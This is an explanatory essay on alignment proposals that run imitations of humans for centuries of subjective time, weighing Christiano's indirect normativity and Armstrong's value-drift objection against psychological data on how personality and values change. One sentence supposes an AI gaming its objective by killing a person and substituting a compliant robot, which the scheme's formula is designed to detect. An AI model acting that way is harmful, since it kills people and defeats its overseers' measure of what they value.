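# How human values might change over centuries of subjective time, and what that means for imitations of humans

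## What does it mean to run an imitation of a human for centuries?

In AI safety research, an imitation of a human is a system that thinks or acts as a particular person would, or as people in general would. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one because nobody knows how to write human values in code, and a good enough copy of a decent person would have those values too. Some of these proposals have the copy think or work for far longer than any person has lived, and it is an open question whether its values would survive that.

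An emulation is a hypothetical computer simulation of a scanned human brain, detailed enough to behave as the person would. A learned imitator is a model trained on examples to predict what humans say or do. The language models behind today's chatbots start out as learned imitators, because they are first trained to predict human text.

A simulated human and a language model are less alike than they sound. An essay titled *Alignment* contrasts a simulation of a human's molecules, whose output looks like a human pursuing some goal, with a language model given the heading "Notes From a Prompt Factory". The model's best continuation is fiction, because a text with that heading on today's internet would be fiction. The model predicts documents, so it imitates people only as far as documents record them. In *Jeremy Gillen's shortform*, Gillen argues that a true simulator of a person, faithful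 to the algorithms the brain runs, would have that person's goals, and says he was wrong to think of language models as simulators. Later training complicates the comparison further. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that imitation makes it easy for developers to get helpful and honest behaviour from current models, and predicts that future systems will rely on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and lose that benefit.

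Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. An emulation is a program that runs faster on a faster computer, so its subjective time can differ from the time that passes outside. If it runs *s* times faster than a human brain, *T* subjective years take *T*/*s* years outside. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective century takes 36.5 days and ten thousand subjective years take a decade. At a million times human speed, ten thousand subjective years take less than four days. If a hundred copies of an emulation each work for one subjective year, they do a century of work, but each is only a year older. The term applies more loosely to a language model, which has no continuous experience to measure. The nearest equivalent is probably the time a person would need to do the same amount of thinking.

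"Values" here means the things a mind treats as worth pursuing or protecting for their own sake, as distinct from its beliefs about how to get them. Someone who stops eating fish after learning that fish feel pain has changed a belief, but their values would change only if they cared more or less about pain itself. Value drift is the cumulative change in a mind's values, whatever the cause. It can be for the better, as when a man outgrows his father's bigotry, or for the worse, as when he adopts it.

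### Why anyone would want a long run

One reason to run emulations faster than human speed is a lack of time. In one scenario from the debate, a research team is a week ahead of rivals who are building dangerous AI, but still has perhaps five years of hard thinking to do about ethics and safety. Emulations of the team, running at about 260 times human speed, could do that thinking in a week.

In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion from 2012, one participant compared using emulations this way to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the task. On that view, living researchers may as well solve the problem themselves, and using emulations makes sense only for someone who has very little time but enormous computing power. That is a fair description of the scenario, but the objection concerns how likely the scenario is and leaves open what would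 happen in it.

The other reason to run an imitation for centuries is that some proposals would use its conclusions as the AI's goal.

### Christiano's indirect normativity

*Indirect normativity*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as an attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of stating them directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave what was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats.

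The construction begins with a real person and a lot of detailed data about him, such as brain scans. The virtual human is defined as the simplest system that would match the data, according to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The construction then places this virtual human in a simulated environment with practically unlimited computing power, where he can make copies of himself, build a pleasant place to work and assemble a community to work with. He deliberates about what is good for as long as it takes. The process finally outputs a number, *U*, and the real-world AI's only goal is to make *U* as large as possible.

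Christiano argued in *Formalizing value extrapolation* that having an AI maximize a number produced by a sealed calculation can make sense, because the people inside the calculation can simulate the AI outside, watch it reason about them, and set the number accordingly. An AI that understood this would try to behave as they would want. They could even use the number to encourage it to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

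Nobody has to run the imitation for centuries, either. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on a personal blog, compares *U* to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2<sup>100</sup>. That number is easy to define and infeasible to count, but mathematicians can estimate it well. The hope is that a capable AI could likewise estimate *U*. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends QACI, a later plan in this family, on similar grounds. It argues that the designers need only point firmly at human values, and the AI will work out what those values are.

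The design leaves nearly all of moral philosophy to the virtual human. A participant in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked it because it takes fewer positions than its rivals on meta-ethics, the question of what moral claims are and what could make them true. But it relies heavily on the virtual human's deliberation, which Christiano expected to converge if it went on long enough.

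Christiano wrote in the abstract that he did not think the proposal was "an adequate solution to the AI control problem". *Formalizing value extrapolation* immediately raised one difficulty. Suppose the definition of *U* replaces the brain scans with a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint from which nobody can in practice recover the original, and an instruction to search by brute force for the scans that produced it. *U* would still be the same number, but an AI that could not break the hash would learn nothing from the definition alone, not even that torturing people is likely to score badly. So the AI needs more than a correct definition of *U* to get a usable idea of what scores well.

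Years later, Christiano conceded that it was unclear whether an AI able to acquire power would be able to reason about such an abstract definition. He added a concern that he called more minor: the hypothetical humans would live in conditions very unlike those of any real person, and might therefore reach bad conclusions, "or at least conclusions different from ours".

This minor concern is the larger one for the question of drift, and Christiano himself gave an example of it in 2012. A person who woke up among computers that seemed infinitely powerful would soon realize that his situation was hypothetical. He might then change his mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter morally. It is hard to say whether he would have learned a fact or changed a value. Either way, the setting the designers put him in would have caused the change, and no real person's reflection would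 have included that step.

Others in the same discussion pointed out that the virtual human has to create his surroundings from scratch, and that early choices about them could affect every later choice. He also has to keep his own values steady while he emulates other people and organizes them into a working society, which one participant thought far too hard for one person. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a similar worry about an earlier stage, when engineers decide which human traits to model. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to be hungry is also part of what lets people feel for others who suffer. The essay argues that the conclusions reached over hundreds of subjective years could depend strongly on each such decision, so engineers would be settling moral questions that they believed were technical.

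Christiano's later sketch moves the deliberation into the real world, where actual people think things over while the AI keeps them safe. It includes a running check on who they are becoming. At short intervals, say every hour, the person judges how much of what he values was lost when he turned into the person he now is, from 0% for nothing to 100% for everything. If *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> is the loss in interval *i* and *V* is the score that the people finally give the outcome, the AI's goal is the product

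*U* = *V* × (1 − *ℓ*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *ℓ*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *ℓ*<sub>n</sub>).

The factors are multiplied mainly to catch tampering. If the AI killed the person and replaced him with a compliant robot, one factor would fall to zero, and so would the product. But multiplication also heavily penalizes slow change. A loss of one part in ten thousand each day, too small for anyone to notice, leaves about 2.6% after a century. Christiano expected the hourly losses to be exceptionally small, and thought this way of combining them had many problems. Still, the formula shows that a scheme of this kind needs some view on how much a person can change before his verdict stops counting as his.

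### Armstrong's objection

A common defence of such schemes is that any attempt to design a safe AI takes a lot of thinking, so there can be nothing wrong with handing the thinking to a copy of oneself. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied that "more thinking" covers both solving specific problems and changing one's own values. He would be fairly comfortable with ten copies of himself each spending a subjective week on ten theorems and returning proofs or counter-examples. But an AI told to do whatever a copy of him would have done after thinking about morality for ten thousand years seemed to him to "positively beg for value drift".

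The most obvious difference is duration, since no copy in the theorem case ages by more than a week, while the moral philosopher ages by more than half a million weeks. Armstrong also pointed to the nature of the problem and the bandwidth of the output, meaning how much the copy can send back, and these may matter as much as the time. A proof is right or wrong whatever its author cares about, and a stranger can check it line by line, so even a copy that had come to loathe its employers could hand over a valid one. There is no comparable way to check a conclusion about what is good, because the copy that reached it has changed along the way and the people outside have not done the thinking. Worse, the copy is thinking about the very values that might drift, and each moral conclusion it accepts becomes part of the outlook from which it judges the next.

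Many real tasks fall between proving theorems and thinking for ten thousand years. Designing a safer AI, for example, needs both mathematics and judgement about what is worth protecting. Armstrong thought that sorting these cases properly would require a theory of human values, and that people would have to rely on common sense until they had one. He also noted that nobody has said exactly what it would mean for "a copy of Stuart Armstrong" to have "thought" for ten thousand years.

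One reply to Armstrong was that the copy could spend its first few years working out how to guard against drift before starting its other work. This has some merit, because a few years of thought is well within ordinary human experience. Armstrong expected to fail if he tried it with only the resources inside the simulation, though he allowed that the right social arrangements might work. He had already found problems in such schemes that others had not expected, and he barely trusted himself to find the rest. The reply also assumes that a few years are enough to find a method and that the copy will keep wanting to apply it.

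### Staying human and staying the same person

Christiano writes of conclusions that are bad "or at least" different from ours, which conflates two ways a long run might go wrong. The imitation's values might leave the human range, so that it ends up caring about things no human society has cared about, or indifferent to things all of them have protected. Or its values might stay well inside that range but move away from those of the person imitated.

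Suppose a doctor gives a fifth of her income to strangers abroad and has no interest in her ancestry. After three subjective centuries, her emulation values the honour of the family line above everything and thinks strangers' hardship is their own affair. Many people have lived by values like these, so the emulation is still recognisably human, but it is no longer *her*. If she agreed to the scan so that someone with her priorities would have a say in the future, the run has completely failed to achieve that.

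An imitation could drift far from the values of the person it imitates and still stay within the range of human values. An imitation that stays close to that person's values will almost always stay within the human range too, the exception being when the person was already at the edge of it. Staying the same person is therefore a stricter requirement than staying recognizably human, so evidence that an imitation would remain recognizably human does little to show that it would remain the same person.

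How strict the tests need to be depends on the job. A copy that proves theorems for a week only needs to pass both narrowly. A group of emulations representing humanity might do tolerably well even if each one's values drifted, as long as together they stayed within the range of what people care about. Christiano's original construction leaves less room for change, because it uses one person's data and gives that person's final verdict control over everything the AI does. Still, nobody could reasonably require that person not to change at all, since a man of sixty does not have quite the values he had at thirty, and few would say he is a different person.

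## How much do adult values change in an ordinary lifetime?

Psychologists have followed some people from school into their late seventies, but they have mostly measured personality. Very few have tracked values for more than a few years. Personality traits are a person's relatively enduring, automatic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour, and most researchers now sort them into the "Big Five": openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). People can share a trait but hold very different values, as a conscientious doctor and a conscientious torturer do. But someone who becomes more agreeable probably also comes to care more about other people, so changes in personality are some guide to changes in values. There is hardly any other evidence of how values change over fifty years.

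### Three kinds of change

Rank-order stability is how much people keep their place relative to one another. Researchers measure it with the correlation between scores at two times, which is 1 if everyone's relative position stays the same and 0 if early scores don't help predict later ones. Mean-level change is the average rise or fall across a group, usually expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread (about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average). Individual change is how far each person moves, which can't be worked out from the other two measures.

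Suppose five people rate how much they care about helping strangers, from 0 to 10, at the age of 20 and again at 60.

| | At 20 | At 60, if everyone rises together | At 60, if they change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Chloe | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Dan | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Eve | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Correlation with scores at 20 | | 1 | 0 |

If everyone rises together, rank-order stability is perfect even though all five have changed. If they change places, the average is 5 at both 20 and 60, but four of the five have moved and Eve cares half as much about strangers as she used to. The group average is the least informative of the three measures for predicting what will happen to an emulation of one person.

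*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019), one of the longest studies of personality, compared what 1,795 Americans reported about themselves at school in 1960 with what they reported fifty years later. The average score for vigour, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 both times. Yet 17.4% of participants' scores had fallen, and 15.4% had risen, by more than chance would easily explain.

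The remaining two-thirds had not necessarily stayed the same. To decide who had changed, Damian and colleagues used the reliable change index:

index = (later score − earlier score) / *S*,

where *S* is the typical difference between two scores when nothing but error in the questionnaire separates them. A person counts as changed only if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and about 5% of people would pass that test by luck if nobody had changed. Judging by the spread and reliability of the vigour scale, a score had to move by roughly 0.4, so somebody who went from 0.4 to 0.7 would count as unchanged. On the average trait about 40% of people changed reliably. Almost everyone (97.9%) did so on at least one of the ten traits, though with ten chances luck alone would produce about 40%. A more telling figure is that 58.9% changed reliably on four or more.

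### What measurement error does to the figures

People's answers to a questionnaire depend partly on their mood, how carefully they read and how a question happens to strike them that day. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University score the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that an idea would be repeated. Agreement between the two scores was .59 (1 would be perfect), with a margin of error from .35 to .76. On the ten-point scale, a person's score had to move by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed. But the weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria stayed much the same, so the raw scores alone would greatly exaggerate how much their values changed in three weeks.

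Random error of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero. Psychologists describe how free a test is from error by its reliability, which they often estimate as the correlation between two sittings so close together that nobody has really changed. If the reliabilities at the two times are *a* and *b*, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*a* × *b*),

and dividing the observed figure by the square root gives an estimate of the true one. With a reliability of .75 at both times, people who had not changed at all would show a correlation of .75, and a true stability of .80 would look like .60.

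In the fifty-year study, the average observed correlation was .23. Reliability averaged about .80 for the questionnaire used in 1960 and .76 for the shorter one used later, so the formula gives a corrected correlation of about .29. Damian and colleagues' more elaborate model gave .31. These corrections are only as accurate as the reliability estimates, which came from 38 people who took the questionnaires two weeks apart. For the "mature personality" scale, an observed correlation of .18 became .43 under one method of estimating the error and .31 under another.

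Small differences in yearly stability make a large difference over a lifetime. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019), a post on a psychology research blog, reports that reliabilities in one collection of personality studies ranged from .4 to .9, and that stability from one year to the next was .98 after correction. *Personality Over Time* (2021), on the same blog, calculated .96 from an older and smaller set of studies. If the same fraction *s* survives each year, the correlation after *t* years is *s*<sup>t</sup>. A yearly stability of .98 gives a correlation of .82 after ten years and .36 after fifty, whereas .96 gives about .66 and .13. The corrected .31 from the fifty-year study lies between the two fifty-year predictions, much closer to the higher one.

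Replication Index points out that the assumption of a constant rate may be false, in which case the .96 figure could understate long-term stability. Few studies last more than ten years, so it is hard to tell. The assumption matters even more for projections beyond a human lifespan, like the one attempted in the next section.

### Personality from school to retirement

Personality tends to be more stable in people who are older when researchers first measure them. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, pooled 3,217 correlations from 152 studies and estimated stability over a standard interval of 6.7 years. It was .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years and .64 at 30, and it levelled off at about .74 between 50 and 70.

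Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, repeated the 2000 meta-analysis with studies published since 2005, covering 178,503 people, and found little sign that stability increases after age 25. They had reason to distrust the earlier pattern because the 2000 meta-analysis had grouped its estimates by age, and they note that the figure for an age group often rested on only a handful of studies. Some studies had also found that stability declines again in old age while others had not, so Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) examined that question in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*.

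So a person scanned at 30 may already be about as settled as people get, but that is still not very settled. If two people are picked at random from a population whose scores follow a bell curve, then at a stability of .74, the one who scores higher today has about a 76% chance of still scoring higher in seven years.

Longer follow-ups of adults are rare. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, describe one in which 281 middle-aged men took a personality test in 1947 and 99 of them took it again thirty years later. Correlations between the two tests ranged from .28 to .74, depending on the scale. In another follow-up, of Harvard graduates from about age 22 to about 67, the correlations were .20 for neuroticism, .19 for extraversion and .38 for openness. Neither group was typical of the public, and the intervals differ, but the results suggest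 that an adult first measured in middle age keeps more of his personality over the following decades than one first measured at 22, which is relevant to choosing whom to copy.

The two studies that followed people the longest both began in adolescence, and their results seem to disagree. Harris and colleagues studied Scottish children born in 1936. When the children were about 14, their teachers rated them on six characteristics, such as perseverance and stability of moods, with a single question for each. Of the original 1,208 children, 174 took part again at about 77. They rated themselves on the same six questions, and each asked a friend or relative to rate them too. No characteristic showed a positive correlation between the teacher's rating and either later rating that was distinguishable from zero, and the highest was .12. The American study found an average correlation of .23 before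 correction, so the Scottish result alone is not enough to conclude that nothing of a child's personality lasts into old age.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from who did the rating. The Americans rated themselves both times, while the Scottish study compared a teacher's ratings with someone else's 63 years later. Two people often rate the same person differently, even at the same time. At 77, the participants' ratings of themselves correlated at only .26 to .48 with ratings by their friends or relatives. If teachers and pupils would have agreed no better than that, a true stability of .31 would have appeared in the Scottish data as a correlation between .08 and .15. With so few participants, the margin of error is about .15 either way, so the study could easily have missed as much stability as the Americans showed.

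Harris and colleagues tried to remove the effects of the raters with a more complex model. Its estimates were .26 for stability of moods and .22 for conscientiousness, much like the American figures. But the margins of error were very wide, and the other four characteristics still showed no clear stability. They warn that the model's strong assumptions about what causes what make a finding of stability more likely.

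The change of rater cannot fully explain the Scottish result. A study in Hawaii also compared teachers' ratings of schoolchildren with self-reports, from 799 people about forty years later, and found correlations from .00 for neuroticism to .29 for extraversion. But the Scots were about ten years older at the end than the Americans who gave the same kind of report both times, and illness and loss in late life may have changed some of them more than others. The Scots who came back had also been brighter and more dependable than average as children, and a narrower range of people tends to weaken a correlation. That American study deserves more weight than the Scottish one because it used the same kind of report at both ends, had ten times as many people and used fuller questionnaires.

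With a correlation of .31, a person's character at 16 only weakly predicts their character at 66. Of two teenagers picked at random, the one who scores higher on a typical trait at 16 has about a 60% chance of scoring higher at 66, compared with 50% by chance. A girl who is tidier than 84% of her classmates can expect to be tidier than about 62% of them at 66.

#### Which way people change

*Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) combined 92 samples and found that people on average become more conscientious, emotionally stable and assertive, especially between 20 and 40. Psychologists call this general trend maturation, because it makes people better at getting along with others and meeting their obligations. Openness and the livelier side of extraversion rise in adolescence and fall in old age.

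Its size is less certain. The same meta-analysis found changes of about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation within a decade, which would add up to roughly a full standard deviation between ages 20 and 70 on traits such as conscientiousness. But most of its studies lasted less than ten years, so the total is an extrapolation. Pooling many studies reduces random error but cannot correct the original studies' limitations, as Replication Index's *The Black Box of Meta-Analysis* points out. The newer meta-analysis by Bleidorn and colleagues found slightly smaller changes over a lifetime than earlier work had suggested, although emotional stability rose by more.

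Damian and colleagues could measure the total directly. The average change over fifty years was 0.63 standard deviations, ranging from none for vigour to well over one for mature personality. They took this as evidence against the idea that each person eventually returns to a set point, since the changes had kept accumulating. However, the 0.63 may be too high. When they compared people in their twenties with people in their sixties on the same questionnaire, the difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The 1960 records also do not distinguish a skipped question from a score of zero, which could have made the teenagers look less mature than they were.

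On this evidence, if an imitation aged as people do, its character would improve somewhat over the first few decades. It is unclear whether it would age that way. Researchers have linked maturation to work, lasting relationships and leaving school, but they do not know how much these experiences cause it. An emulation that spends forty subjective years in a simulated office thinking about ethics would have some of these experiences but not others.

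#### More typical, but less like oneself

The fifty-year study is also relevant to the difference between staying recognizably human and staying the same person. Each participant's ten scores form a profile, which might show that she is tidier than she is sociable. Damian and colleagues correlated each participant's profile at 16 with their profile at 66. The average correlation was .37, and individual correlations ranged from −.69 (close to a reversal) to .98 (almost no change).

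The average correlation of .37 between people's teenage and older profiles partly reflects what people have in common. Most people of any age describe themselves as more considerate than impulsive, for example, so any two profiles tend to look somewhat alike. When the researchers paired each teenager's profile with that of a randomly chosen older participant, the average correlation was still .25. After they subtracted the average profile at each age, to leave only what was distinctive about each person, the correlation between the younger and older self was .17, against .01 for random pairs. Over the same fifty years, people came to resemble the average of their own age group more closely, with the correlation rising from .51 to .62.

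Error in the questionnaires lowers all of these figures, and ten traits describe a person only crudely. Still, the participants became more typical and kept only a little of what had set them apart at 16. That could encourage someone who wants a copy to preserve a typical decent human character, but it is much less encouraging for someone who wants the copy to keep representing her in particular.

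### Values and attitudes

Most research on values themselves uses the scheme of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who asked people to rate how important each value on a list was as a guiding principle in their lives. The values fall into four broad groups. Conservation covers security, tradition and conformity, and its opposite is openness to change. Self-transcendence is concern for the welfare of others and for nature, and its opposite is self-enhancement, the pursuit of power and achievement.

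*Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) charts people's values at each year of age from 18 to 75. Older people care more about conservation and less about openness to change. They also care more about self-transcendence and less about self-enhancement, but these differences are smaller. Their lower scores for openness seem to come mainly from valuing hedonism less, while the value people place on directing their own lives hardly differs with age.

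These are differences between people of different ages, though, and women of 70 and 20 grew up in different times. Only a study that follows the same people can begin to separate the effect of growing older from that of being born earlier. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024), only a handful of studies have followed adults' values, and most of those lasted between three months and three years. Milfont and colleagues (2016), for instance, followed adults in New Zealand for three years. Only two studies had looked at adult life as a whole, one using German data spanning 18 and 26 years and the other using 12 years of Dutch data. So there is no study of values comparable to the fifty-year study of personality.

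The limited evidence suggests that values are stable over shorter periods. Vecchione and colleagues followed 270 young adults for eight years, looked at four aspects of change and found "substantial stability". *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* quotes that conclusion and adds that nobody has established whether the same holds later in adulthood. Young adults' values might be expected to be the least stable, since young adults leave home, start work and find partners. But eight years is short enough that a personality trait with a yearly stability of .98 would still show a corrected correlation of .85.

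Attitudes are views on particular matters, such as whether the courts are too lenient, and they depend on beliefs as well as values. Psychologists have traditionally considered them less stable than personality traits, but the evidence for this is limited, according to Replication Index. A low correlation between people's answers at different times could mean either that they keep changing their minds or that they answer inconsistently while their underlying view stays the same.

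In 2020, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey found a way to tell these apart by contrasting two models of how people change. In the "active updating" model, a person who changes her answer has changed her view, and she keeps the new view until something else changes it. In the "settled dispositions" model, she has a fixed underlying view, and her answers scatter around it. Three interviews are enough to separate the models. Suppose a woman answers 2 in the first interview and 6 in the second, on a question where most people's answers average out at 4. If she has updated, the best guess for her third answer is close to 6. If her disposition is settled, her first two answers are equally informative, and the best guess is about 4.

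Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed some people three times. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better than active updating. Most of the apparent change did not last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

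If this is how values work, an imitation's opinions could fluctuate for a long time without lasting change. However, each person's interviews spanned only about four years. A quality with a yearly stability of .98 would still have a stability of .92 after four years, and the noise in ordinary survey answers would make such a slow change very hard to detect. Over fifty years, at the same rate, stability would fall to .36. The survey results are therefore good evidence against frequent, lasting changes of mind, but much weaker evidence about slow drift. An average over thousands of people would also reveal little about the rare person whose outlook changes suddenly, as in a religious conversion.

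### How much change people expect

Anyone deciding whether to trust a long-running copy of herself has to guess how much she would change, and people may be bad at this. In a 2013 study, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about changes in their personalities, values and preferences, some over the past decade and others over the next. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future, which the psychologists called the end of history illusion.

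When a study compares memories with forecasts, the gap between them could come from errors in the memories. People who like to think they have improved may exaggerate how bad they used to be, and they would then report more past change than future change even if their forecasts were accurate. The forecasts are also hard to interpret. Someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction might sensibly give their present answers as the best guess at their future ones, which would look like a prediction of no change. Following the same people for ten years would give better evidence than asking different people to look backwards and forwards.

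*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compares beliefs about change with measured change, which avoids the problem of memory. The researchers asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants rated the Big Five as changing less than nearly all the others. The researchers estimated the actual changes from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Average changes in the Big Five were comparable to those in life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often larger.

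This mistake differs from the end of history illusion because the participants were judging people in general, not forecasting their own lives. The study shows that people wrongly place personality among the most fixed parts of life. It cannot show how much they underestimate the change, because they answered on a scale from "not at all" to "a lot", which has no fixed relation to standard deviations. In both cases people underestimate change, but the evidence for this mistake is better than the evidence for the illusion reported in 2013.

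The common belief that one will stay much the same also bears on the reply to Armstrong that a copy could begin by finding a way to guard against drift. A copy that held this belief might not think the precautions worth several years of work.

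## What happens if those changes continue for centuries?

Nobody has lived for centuries, so the only way to estimate that much change is to use a mathematical model to extend the rates psychologists have measured over decades. Three simple models give nearly the same answer for ten years but very different answers for five hundred. Here, all three start from the yearly stability of .98 estimated for personality, because nobody has a comparable figure for values.

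Suppose we measure how much a person cares about strangers with a single number, where 0 is the average for everyone alive. Each year, chance events such as a friendship abroad, a robbery or a persuasive book push that number up or down. Let *v* be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of these yearly pushes.

### Three models

If people regress towards the average, each keeps 98% of their distance from it every year and then receives that year's push:

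next year's value = 0.98 × this year's value + push.

The correlation with the starting values after *t* years is then 0.98<sup>t</sup>, which is .82 after ten years, .13 after a hundred and about .00004 after five hundred. If thousands of copies of one person each lived their own life, their values would spread out at first. But the yearly shrinking reduces the effect of old pushes as well as that of the original values, so the variance among the copies would level off at *v* / (1 − 0.98²), or about 25*v*. Under this model, the variance among people in general is the same, so a typical yearly push is about a fifth of the standard deviation among people.

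A random walk leaves out the shrinking:

next year's value = this year's value + push.

Past changes never fade, so the variance among the copies grows without limit. After *t* years it is *t* × *v*, where *v* is the variance added each year. After 500 years, it is about twenty times the variance among living people. About half the copies of an exactly average person would then be more than three of living people's standard deviations from the human average, compared with about one in 370 living people.

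In a fixed-core model, part of what distinguishes a person never changes. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, built a model with such a part, which might be a person's genes or a lasting habit of interpreting events in a certain way. If the core accounts for a share *c* of the differences between people, and everything else has a yearly stability *r*, then

correlation after *t* years = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*<sup>t</sup>.

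The second term shrinks toward zero, so the correlation falls toward *c* but never below it. The equations that Fraley and Roberts fitted to data imply a floor of about .51 for adults. If *c* is .5 and *r* is .96, the correlation between one year and the next is .98.

The table compares the models and gives the spread among copies of one person in multiples of the standard deviation among living people. The random walk's correlations assume that people start out differing as much as living people do.

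| | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with the start** | | | |
| Regression to the average | .82 | .13 | .00004 |
| Random walk | .85 | .45 | .22 |
| Fixed core | .83 | .51 | .50 |
| **Spread among copies** | | | |
| Regression to the average | 0.58 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Random walk | 0.63 | 1.99 | 4.45 |
| Fixed core | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If values regress to the average, copies lose what distinguished the original person but stay within the human range. After 500 years, nobody could tell copies of a saint from copies of a swindler by how much they cared about strangers, and neither group would contain more extreme cases than an ordinary crowd. Under a random walk, people keep more of their place relative to others because nothing draws their values together, but those values are much less likely to stay within the human range. If each person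 has a fixed core of values and we pick two people at random, the one who cares more about strangers today would have a two-in-three chance of caring more in 500 years.

The reassuring half of the first result depends on the assumption that the population stays as varied as before. If it does while people change places within it, those at the extremes must on average move inwards, and the 0.98 simply reflects this. It does not show what, if anything, would keep a lone emulation near the human average. Perhaps other people's disapproval is much of what keeps humans there, in which case an emulation thinking by itself would lose that influence.

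None of the models includes a trend, either. In the fifty-year American study, the average trait changed by 0.63 standard deviations. At that rate, after 500 years the average copy would be 6.3 standard deviations from where it started, far outside the human range. A constant rate is a poor guess, since much of the known change happens between ages 20 and 40, but whether the trend would stop depends on what causes it.

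### How far sixty years of data can tell the models apart

After sixty years, the predicted correlation is .30 for regression to the average and .54 for both a random walk and a fixed core. A long enough study could therefore distinguish regression from the other two. Correlations over that period couldn't distinguish a random walk from a fixed core, but the spread of scores could. Under a random walk, 80-year-olds would differ from one another about 1.8 times as much as 20-year-olds do. The fifty-year study found that people grew more typical of their age group, which counts somewhat against a random walk. But a questionnaire has a highest and a lowest possible score, so it could miss some of the widening.

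That study's corrected correlation of .31 also seems to favor regression, which predicts .36 after fifty years, while a random walk predicts .58 and a fixed core predicts .56. But the participants were about 16 at the start, and a fixed core's influence might take time to appear. In Fraley and Roberts's simulations, the fixed core shapes a person gradually, and the correlation levels off at about .25 for people first measured at age 1 and .47 for those first measured at age 10.

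Their evidence for a floor came from 3,218 correlations in 124 samples. For neuroticism, the correlation between age 1 and later ages stopped falling at around .20 to .30. The full model's typical error in predicting the correlations was .186, compared with .250 without the constant part. But the adult floor of .51 is an extrapolation from equations fitted to data that stop at age 30, and no study had followed anyone from 8 to 30. Those equations also imply a correlation of only about .76 between one adult year and the next, far below .98, so they probably describe children better than adults.

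Others have put the floor for personality much higher. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, attributed 83% of the reliable differences in personality to stable influences, compared with roughly half for life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood. In an earlier version of these estimates, the remaining influences change so fast that people should be as similar to their former selves after twenty years as after ten. Replication Index checked this against a survey that measured Americans three times, about ten years apart. For neuroticism, the correlation was .78 over the first decade, .80 over the second and .72 over the full twenty years, so people were still becoming less like their former selves after the first decade.

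Three measurements are enough to separate measurement error from real change, assuming regression to the average. The reliability is .78 × .80 / .72, or .87. Dividing .72 by that gives a twenty-year stability of .83, or just over .99 a year. James Conley, whose analysis produced the .98, replied that using the same questionnaire each time had probably inflated the result. Even at .99 a year, the correlation would fall to .37 after one century and .007 after five, so a slower rate only delays its decline towards zero. Testing whether it levels off above zero takes at least a fourth measurement, and Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019) notes that few studies have one.

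The evidence on attitudes and values has the same gap. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) found settled dispositions in survey answers, meaning that each person's answers varied around a stable baseline, but those answers covered only a few years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that longer surveys increasingly show changes after major life transitions, which conflicts with the conclusion from short surveys that lasting change is rare in adults.

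Imitations raise a further problem that more measurements would not solve. Fraley and Roberts note that the constant part could lie in a person's surroundings instead of in the person, and that their model would make the same predictions either way. A man may stay devout for fifty years because he was born that way or because he never left his village. If an emulation of him were moved to a simulated office, it would keep the floor only in the first case.

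### Which causes of change would an imitation still have?

Bodily ageing is the easiest cause of change to remove. An emulation's simulated neurons need not die or lose their connections, and its arteries cannot harden. The Future of Life Institute, describing the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, presents emulations as having no ageing processes. Removing ageing would probably prevent some of the changes that illness and failing senses bring in late life. It would not undo damage present when the brain was scanned, and designers who wanted perfect fidelity might choose to simulate ageing. A learned imitator has no body and can reproduce the effects of ageing only to the extent that its training text records them.

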